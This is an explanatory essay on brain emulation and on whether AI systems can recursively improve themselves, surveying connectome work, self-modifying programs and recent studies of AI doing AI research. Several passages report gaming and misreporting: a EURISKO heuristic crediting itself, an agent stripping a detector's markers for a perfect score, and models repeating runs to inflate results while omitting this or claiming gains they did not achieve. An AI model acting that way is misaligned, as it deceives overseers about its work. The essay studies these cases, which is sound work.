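A 2023 optogenetic experiment suggests why the map is not enough. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they do not touch. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes these signalling molecules. But up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and both still behave normally. Some of the detail in the map must therefore be unimportant, though nobody yet knows which.

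The difficulty of the problem only partly explains the slow progress. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the worm has never had a large project with steady funding.

### The fly

The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells, and correcting its mistakes took about 33 person-years.

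Philip Shiu and his colleagues built the simplest possible working model from this map. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. In a simplified form, the equation for neuron i is

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + w Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

where Vᵢ is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, τ sets how fast the charge leaks away, and sⱼ(t) is the series of pulses from neuron j. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits other neurons. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Shiu's team used the same settings for every neuron and found the one overall constant, w, by trial and error.

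Although the model was crude, when the researchers stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active. Stimulating the touch sensors on the antennae activated the neurons that make a fly groom itself. The connectome therefore contained much of the information needed to model simple reflexes in an animal whose brain is largely wired from birth.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, attracted a lot of attention with a video of this brain model in a virtual body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the simplifications involved. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon uses only a handful. The engineers set by hand how much each one affects turning or speed.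 A separate program, which had learned to imitate the gait of real flies, moves the legs. The virtual fly's eyes have almost no influence on what it does, and it cannot learn. The copied brain therefore determines roughly when the fly turns, stops or eats, and ordinary software does the rest. Eon Systems warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can reproduce an animal's behaviour.

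Newer maps may remove the need for some of these shortcuts. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in June 2026, that traces how a fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map suggests that local circuits share the control of behaviour, so a model of the brain alone would leave out some of the circuits involved. In September a team that included the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology published a map of a male fly's central nervous system, the equivalent of a brain and spinal cord (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). It contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

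Within days, people were posting videos that supposedly showed the male fly's brain playing video games. Mineault examined their methods and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The system that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of visual input. In other cases, people had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learned the task without the connectome.

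### From flies to people

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the female fly's. At $100 a neuron, mapping a whole human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the work of correcting the map by hand grew in proportion, it would take 20 million person-years. Both estimates are probably too low for today's methods, because human neurons are larger and more tangled than a fly's, but better AI should keep reducing both the cost and the labor.

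The largest densely mapped piece of mammal brain is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The MICrONS project published the map in 2025. The piece contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than the fly's brain, and 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. People have checked the mapping of only a small fraction of the neurons. The sample is especially valuable because the researchers had filmed the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare wiring and activity in one animal.

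The project also produced a neural network that accurately predicts how the mouse's neurons will respond to new videos. Its internal connections, like a language model's, come from training rather than being copied from a brain, so it is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers a cubic millimetre, from the temporal cortex. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and researchers had fully checked 104 of them by the time Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Compression might reduce that about a hundredfold.

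All this takes only money and patience, since preserved tissue keeps. But Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a living mammal for the foreseeable future. They propose studying worms, fish and flies to learn how a neuron's structure and proteins determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to mammals, where only the structure is available. The plan is sensible, but the rules may not transfer well. Many worm neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of pulses, and a mammal's cortex is shaped much more by learning than a fly's brain is.

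In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected much faster progress. He pointed to existing models of a couple of dozen brain regions and to IBM's plan to simulate 10,000 cortical neurons. He thought it "conservative" to conclude that there would be "effective models for all of the brain" by the mid-2020s. That forecast has failed. Some supercomputer simulations approach the human brain in size, but their neurons are very simple and their wiring comes from statistical rules, because nobody has a map of a human brain's real wiring.

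Kurzweil said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, but that trend was too steep. Zanichelli and colleagues track a slightly different measure, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once multiplied by the recording speed. It has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years. Doubling every year would have raised it more than a hundred-thousandfold. The brain-scanning robots that Kurzweil predicted also do not exist.

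### Can a copy design something better?

If the technical problems were solved, a computer could run a faithful copy of a chip designer's brain. The computer's owner could make more copies and, with enough hardware, speed them up, though perhaps never by Drexler's factor of a million. But the copies would know no more than the original designer did about how a brain produces ideas. Emulation would therefore satisfy the mind premise without providing the knowledge that the successor premise seems to require.

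When an interviewer asked Kurzweil whether engineers would simply copy a brain into a supercomputer, he said he would rather describe it as a "full understanding of the methods of the human brain", which would provide new techniques for AI. People could use that understanding to design a better mind. But this approach faces Allen's objection that brain science is too slow, which copying was supposed to avoid.

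Sandberg and Bostrom take a middle position. They think emulation requires little understanding of how the whole brain works but a good deal of knowledge about its components, if only to know which data to collect. They also suggest that the copies could learn the rest through experiments, for which an emulation would be an ideal subject. A neuroscientist cannot record every neuron in a living brain or rerun the same thought with one synapse changed, but could routinely do both with an emulation. The scientist could also pause and save the emulation, alter it, and restore it if the change did harm. A team of emulated neuroscientists could run these experiments on copies of themselves.

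Some evidence suggests that such study would be useful. Biologists found a ring of neurons in the fly's brain that works as a compass. As the fly turns, a patch of activity moves around the ring. The ring's wiring made its design easy to see. But much of a human brain's organisation comes from a lifetime of learning, and may not be so tidy.

Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, and a discouraging one. Engineers can read every weight in a language model, stop it at any point and repeat any calculation, so they have the same perfect access that an emulation would give. They still cannot explain most of what a large model does. But the models keep improving, because engineers can change the design or the training, see whether the model scores higher, and keep what works.

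Emulated researchers could also proceed by trial and error. They could test a drug-like change to an adult brain in hours, but a change to how the brain grows would require a simulated childhood, which takes 20 years at normal speed and more than ten weeks at a hundred times that. Evolution has also had a long time to find the easy improvements, at least those that do not need a bigger head or more food.

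There would also be few copies at first. By the memory estimates above, a data centre with half a million accelerators could hold between a dozen and about 75 people as spiking networks. If emulation needs the electrophysiological level, the same data centre could not run even one person at normal speed. A dozen excellent researchers who never sleep would be useful, but the field already has several hundred excellent human researchers.

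The better reply is that a copied AI engineer could work on AI instead of on brains, using the same methods as the original. The successor would be a trained network with nothing of the engineer's brain in it, so the copy's ignorance of its own workings would matter no more than a human engineer's does. Emulations could then still design their successors, but they would be a source of labour for machine learning, not an alternative to it. Machine learning has also advanced without them. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake brain emulation, and the people still trying to build an emulation now use AI to trace neurons.

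## What counts as a machine designing its successor

If an emulated engineer trained a better neural network, that network would be a successor in the sense the 2000 argument requires. A program that adjusts its own settings or rewrites part of its own code is a less clear case. At least one program was rewriting its own rules by 1981 and no runaway improvement followed, so the successor premise has to involve more than self-modification.

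### Good's argument

I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could. Since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design one better than itself, a step Good left implicit. The new machine would also be ultraintelligent and could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

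The argument compares the machine with one person, but designing a modern AI system takes thousands of engineers several years and a great deal of computing power for experiments. A machine could outdo each engineer and still fall short of what they achieve together. Running thousands of copies of the machine could make up the difference.

Good's definition also requires more than the argument needs. A machine that wrote poor poetry but excelled at AI research could still design its successor. The machine does not have to rewrite its own code, either. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, Good described a feedback process in technology, which could run through many AI systems, people and laboratories. Whether that process would be an explosion is a separate question that depends on the compounding premise.

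### Building something better than oneself

The Register's suggestion that no machine can exceed its inventor's intelligence has some intuitive appeal. A maker seems to need everything that goes into the product, plus the ability to assemble it, so the product ought to be simpler than the maker.

Random mutation and natural selection have no intelligence, yet they produced human brains from ancestors that had no brains. This shows that a process can produce something more intelligent than itself, but not that it can do so quickly, since evolution took billions of years.

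The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s how a machine could do it. He imagined a constructor, A, that can build any machine X if it has a description of X, written d(X). A second device, B, copies descriptions. A controller, C, has A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine. When the three devices hold a description of themselves, they reproduce:

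(A + B + C) with d(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) with d(A + B + C)

B copies the description without reading it, so the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Living cells turned out to work in much the same way, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it in a separate process.

Now add some further machine, D, to the description:

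(A + B + C) with d(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) with d(A + B + C + D)

The offspring can do whatever D does, even if the parent cannot. For example, if D is a calculator, a machine that cannot add has built one that can. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others that are as complex as themselves or more so.

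This answers the objection about building, but something still has to write the description of D. Evolution does so through copying errors, nearly all of which are useless or harmful. A designer also needs a source of possible changes and a way to tell which ones are improvements. Neither has to be as capable as the product. For example, a coach with a stopwatch can identify runners who are much faster than the coach. Judging is harder without a clear measure, as with the open-ended research problems on which today's models are weakest.

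### Four things a machine can change

An AI system consists of a trained model and a harness, the code around the model that manages its search, memory and tools. A system might therefore change its settings (such as how long it reasons before answering), its harness or its weights, or it might replace the whole model by designing and training a new one.

| What changes | Does the change last? | What judges it? | Does the improved system do the next round? |
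| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settings | Only if the system saves them | Usually a test score | Rarely, because a separate program does the tuning |
| Harness | Until someone replaces the code | A test score, ideally on hidden tasks | Sometimes |
| Weights | Yes, in every copy of the new weights | A test score, and people before release | In a few experiments |
| A new model | Yes | Many tests, and people | Partly, since it helps people build the next one |

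Persistence matters because a system can do better on one task without improving on later ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent, a model that uses tools in a loop to write code. If the agent reminds itself to test the code it is about to submit, the adjustment is temporary, but if it adds a permanent instruction to test all code before submission, it changes how it will behave on every later task.

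The last column of the table separates self-improvement from recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves what produces its own abilities, and the improved system carries out the next round. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) notes that an AI system that finds a better algorithm for someone else's problem has not improved itself. The process is also not recursive if people must redesign the search before each new round.

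Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and by how much human oversight remains. The system may improve its behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator or the research process itself. A person may approve each change, an automatic signal may choose the changes while people audit the results, or the system may do everything without human review. Nearly all the papers fall under the second of these arrangements. The sample cannot include unpublished work at the leading AI companies, which may well be the most advanced.

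The evaluator needs its own category because a system that can alter it can appear to improve by lowering the standard. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that self-improvement works better with higher-ranked evaluators. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make a correct answer worse.

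A Chinese paper of September 2026, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, uses a different scale, based on how much the AI decides. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises its five levels. At Level 1 the AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2 it finds its own weak spots and chooses how to fix them. At Level 3 it decides what to learn next, at Level 4 it decides how to adapt after release, and at Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself. The Chinese paper places 75.4 per cent of the 491 earlier papers it classifies at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5.

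Even at Level 5, people may still set the goals, guard the tests and veto releases, so it need not be a closed loop, meaning recursive self-improvement in which no step needs a human. The levels don't measure ability, so a fairly weak program can reach the top one.

### Rules that rewrite rules

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University, arguably qualifies as Level 5. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same form as the things they applied to. A heuristic could therefore modify other heuristics, including those for making new ones.

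In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO in a national tournament of a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. The program fought simulated battles night after night and adjusted its designs. It settled on a fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships. Experienced players thought the fleet looked absurd, but it won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again.

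EURISKO's changes to its rules lasted, and the altered rules made the next changes. But Lenat went through the results each morning and threw out the bad ideas. He credited about 60 per cent of the victory to himself and 40 per cent to the program. His supervision was necessary because EURISKO's ratings of its heuristics could be inflated. It rated them by how often they contributed to something valuable, and one rose almost to the maximum rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors whenever another heuristic led to a discovery. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

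In each field, EURISKO found some good ideas and then fewer and fewer, so it did not achieve runaway self-improvement. Lenat decided that it lacked general knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he turned to a project to write down that knowledge by hand.

### Proof and testing

One way to rule out bad changes is to demand a proof that each change is good. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, on that condition. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own code and the reward it should maximise. While one part of the program gets on with its work, another searches for a proof of this statement about some new piece of code:

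expected reward from switching now > expected reward from continuing to search

The machine switches to a rewrite when it finds a proof that switching now is better than waiting. The value of waiting includes the value of every better rewrite the machine might find later, so it never makes a change that it would do better to postpone. The machine can also rewrite the proof search, which is part of its program.

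Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves a useful program. One obstacle is the number of possible proofs. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, and a proof about real software would be far longer. A more efficient search would help, but the machine may adopt one only after its original search has proved that it should.

A deeper problem is that most useful claims about an AI system can't be proved. Whether a change would help a programming agent fix more of next month's bugs, for example, depends on bugs nobody has written yet. The machine could prove that the change would help only if its axioms already described the world in implausible detail. Gödel's theorem also implies that some real improvements can't be proved to be improvements, so the machine would have to pass them up even if it could search for proofs forever.

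Recent systems therefore replace the proof with a test. A test can be wrong, because a change may score well by luck or help only on the test questions. But a test takes minutes or hours, and it can be run on changes that nobody understands.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how far this can go when the score is reliable. In May 2025 the company reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one of the basic calculations in training the Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose its changes, so the system slightly sped up the training of its own successor. It did not make that successor any cleverer, and people still designed it and ran the training. If each round saved another 1 per cent, halving the training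 time would take 69 rounds.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues also presented in May 2025, comes closer to recursion. It begins with one programming agent. At each step the system picks an agent from its archive and shows it a record of a task it failed. The agent proposes and makes a change to its own harness, while the underlying model stays the same, and the system tests the result. The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, because a poor agent sometimes has excellent descendants. After 80 steps, the best agent fixed 50 per cent of a set of real software bugs, up from 20 per cent. On exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

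When the researchers had the original agent do all the rewriting, the gains were smaller. This is some evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements, which makes sense because the rewriting is programming, and they had become better at programming. But one run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so there were few runs to compare. People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring, and no agent could change those rules. In one experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, an agent cheated its way to a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on.

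The Darwin Gödel Machine's method has also worked with stronger starting agents. Huxiu describes a November 2026 comparison on a harder set of bugs, in which the method raised the share solved from the starting agent's 60.0 per cent to 86.7 per cent. A newer method, ELITE, reached 85.6 per cent in about a ninth of the time by merging ideas from several versions instead of testing every version on the full set of tasks.

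### Models that edit their own weights

A better harness gets more out of a model without adding to its knowledge or understanding, whereas changing the weights alters the model itself. A training program normally makes these changes, but in November 2026 two groups had language models edit their own weights directly, much as a programmer edits code.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights a record of its marked answers to mathematics problems. The model could read its weights and write code to alter them, but it could not use ordinary training. It could also run itself up to 20 times per session to compare the edited and unedited versions. Over eight sessions, it withdrew its edit in five and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

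Much of the gain came from reducing repetition. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The winning edit added 0.5 to a number that helps set how quickly certain layers lose information from earlier text, and the model then finished more of its answers. In the same model family, versions with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to themselves and stopped working. The 27-billion version seems to have acted with some understanding, since it measured the problem first and dropped edits that failed.

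However, it did not carry out the next round as an improved system, because every session started from the original weights. Fan and colleagues leave it to future work to have an edited model edit itself again.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) closed that gap in *Self-WSP*, using a much smaller model of 0.8 billion weights. Whenever an edit raised the model's score on practice questions, the edited model replaced the old one and proposed the next edit. Scores rose from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent for the best version on a set of school mathematics problems, and from 7.0 to 32.2 per cent for the best version on a harder set. This is recursive self-improvement in form, because the changes lasted and the improved system did the next round.

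But there was very little understanding behind the model's edits. When the list of weights was in layer order, 62 per cent of its valid edits were to the first layer. It explained one successful edit with the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from a practice answer. Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that made random edits. On the easier problems random editing reached 32.8 per cent, against 31.9 for the model under the same rules, though the model did better on the harder ones. They did not try random edits in the later set-up that produced the 62.2. When the original, unedited model proposed all the edits, the results were about as good on average. The model had become no better at editing models, though it had become much better at mathematics, mainly because it finished more of its answers.

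### AIDE²

The most thorough recent test is AIDE², which the company Weco AI presented in September 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on AI development tasks: training a predictive model, finding a good method for a hard scheduling or routing puzzle, or improving another agent's harness. It writes a solution and revises it in response to its scores until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and results and rewrites the code. The rewritten agent then does all the tasks, and the system keeps it only if its average grade beats the best so far.

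The grade comes from data that the research agent never sees, so tuning a solution to the visible score does not help. Every version has the same budget, so none can win by using more resources.

The main run lasted eight days and covered 100 agents, including the initial one. The system accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which its engineers spent two years developing, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

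Some of the "improvements" could have been luck, because there were 99 attempts and the grading was noisy. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, and it matched or beat the human-built agent on all of them. One was a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run.

The improvements were sensible engineering. The first agent always worked on its best solution so far and easily got stuck. The final one divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious to aggressive, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the leading solution. It also gives the model short summaries instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more money for new attempts. One change repaired a scoring script that failed completely whenever a single test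 case crashed. The repair was harmless, but an agent that can edit its own scoring script could also edit it to inflate its scores.

The agents did not become more dishonest on the measure that Srikanth and colleagues used. The researchers had agents speed up small programs that run on AI chips, then checked whether the speed-up survived when the program was part of a real training job. In only 38 cases, the first agent's speed-ups failed this check 21 times (55 per cent) and the final agent's 12 times (32 per cent), although nobody had selected for this improvement. The human-built agent's failed 15 times, too close to 12 to say much about which of the two is more honest.

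Only the harness changed. The language models stayed fixed, with Claude Opus 4.7 running the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash the inner one. In the main run, the outer-loop agent was always the human-built one. Each accepted agent became the starting point for the next rewrite but did not carry it out.

Srikanth and colleagues then checked whether an improved agent would do that job better, in what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first 50 steps and the human-built agent each run the outer loop three times from the same starting point, for 50 steps each time. The improved agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The improved agent got near its final level in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, but the individual runs varied so much that the researchers called the result inconclusive. More repeats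 would have cost too much, though they would have been useful because results of this kind can disappear when repeated. This happened to the best single run in *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of self-improving detectors for faked medical images.

The ignition test matters because runaway improvement requires systems that are better at making improvements, and an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at that. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement so that it must increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance. If the improver stays the same, it has to look for harder-to-find gains each round with the same skill. In the main run of AIDE², the first two accepted rewrites came within six steps, while the last two took 16 and 22 steps.

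The skill didn't clearly carry over, even though both loops consist of editing code to raise a score. One possible reason is that both sets of runs were approaching a ceiling. They ended very close to the 0.778 of the main run, and a harness can get only so much out of a fixed model. If so, a better improver would have had little left to find, and the fair test would be to let it change the model as well. That means training a new model, which costs far more than rewriting a harness and which nobody has yet handed over to an AI system from start to finish.

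## How much of AI research AI now does

AI companies already give AI much of the work of producing a new model. This research consists mainly of choosing a question, designing experiments, writing code, running and watching the training, and judging the results. In late 2026 AI writes most of the code, fixes some training problems, and can design good experiments when the goal is clear. It is less reliable at judging its own results, and people still choose most of the questions.

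The companies' own summary figures are hard to compare. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude may also help a good deal with the other 74 per cent. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI rated a model "High" for self-improvement for the first time. Under its safety framework, as published in 2025, a model reaches that level if it helps the company's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

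### Writing code and running training

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, is the fullest account from inside a company. In May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Many staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

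Claude can also handle vaguer requests than before. On the most open-ended programming tasks, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. The trend is probably real, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, that length was about four minutes. Two years later it was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities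 most useful for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

There is less evidence about AI's role in running and monitoring training. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic chose this example, however, and a list of successes doesn't show how often an engineer has to take over.

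Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run is unlikely to gain as much. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, the total training time fell by 1 per cent.

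AI models are still weak at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests experiment design separately from coding. The model under test decides what to try and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

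Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task set the standard. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score / chip hours the model needs to reach it

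Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, which is like taking about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. An attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, and the difference was mostly due to the expert's salary. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the ratio varies enormously from task to task. The multiplier also measures only how much sooner a model reaches the expert's best score, not how far it goes beyond that score. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores instead, progress was much slower, with a doubling every 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration. So the models have mainly become quicker at finding solutions of roughly expert quality.

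Every task also came with a quick, accurate score, which real research rarely has. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so Claude Opus 5.0 had to find its own way to measure progress. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts didn't do the harder version, so the comparison with people is a little unfair to the model.

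Anthropic tested models on single research decisions. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's was judged better 64 per cent of the time in April. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

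In April 2026 Anthropic also reported on a project in which agents designed every experiment. The problem was how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the strong model would achieve if trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which matters for successor design because a company's improvements have to work at full size.

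### Inventing a method

In a harder test, Epoch AI examined whether models could come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 chip hours, 75 times as many as in TasteVal, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

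On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time the figure was 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Having the right idea was therefore not enough, because a good researcher also has to keep going when a promising method fails at first, and work out whether the problem is in the idea or the code.

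This test is severe, perhaps too severe. Owen and Bye chose only one method, which had already worked, and nobody knows how many people tried and failed to improve on the same baseline. A better but expensive comparison would give the same 3,000 hours to several good researchers who don't know about SDPO.

This result conflicts less with TasteVal than it seems to, because TasteVal tasks reward quickly finding a good combination of known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI solutions by originality. Neither these nor the human experts' solutions contained a component that was new to the literature. Opus 5.5 could therefore beat the experts without inventing anything, whereas Epoch AI's test required invention. Opus 5.5 is also newer than both of the models in Epoch AI's main test.

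In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can carry out every step of a project and still produce something an expert would not accept.

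### Judging results

Training the same model twice usually produces slightly different scores, because training involves random choices. A researcher has to know how large these differences are before calling a change an improvement. If a new method does nothing and scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and a researcher who looks only at that run will think the method works. The same arithmetic applies to choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos.

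When the two models in Epoch AI's main test could not make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. The records show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model made during training). Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though confusion may also have played a part.

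Jaffe and Sherburn found a milder form of the problem. The strongest human experts measured the random variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to make several changes in one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time, which makes it much easier to tell what caused a result.

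Weak judgment reduces the value of AI's other abilities, because someone has to check the work. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. The company now has Claude read every proposed change first. It estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so people or better tools still have to find the rest.

### Choosing questions

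Choosing a question is the hardest part of AI research to test models on, because it may take years to learn whether a question was good. Researchers have mostly compared models' choices with people's.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and to discuss their disagreements. This produced 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one to the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preference 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5's choices matched it 60 per cent of the time, and random choices would match it 50 per cent of the time.

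*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six language models using only literature available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but were far behind on specific approaches. This test penalises originality, because a brilliant proposal that nobody published in 2026 would count as a miss. TASTE has a similar flaw if the experts share a blind spot. Both tests are better at measuring how closely a model's choices match those of researchers than at measuring how good the choices are.

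The same split between designing a study and choosing its question also appears in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with a leading scholar's published work. The models designed better studies but mostly did not pick better questions.

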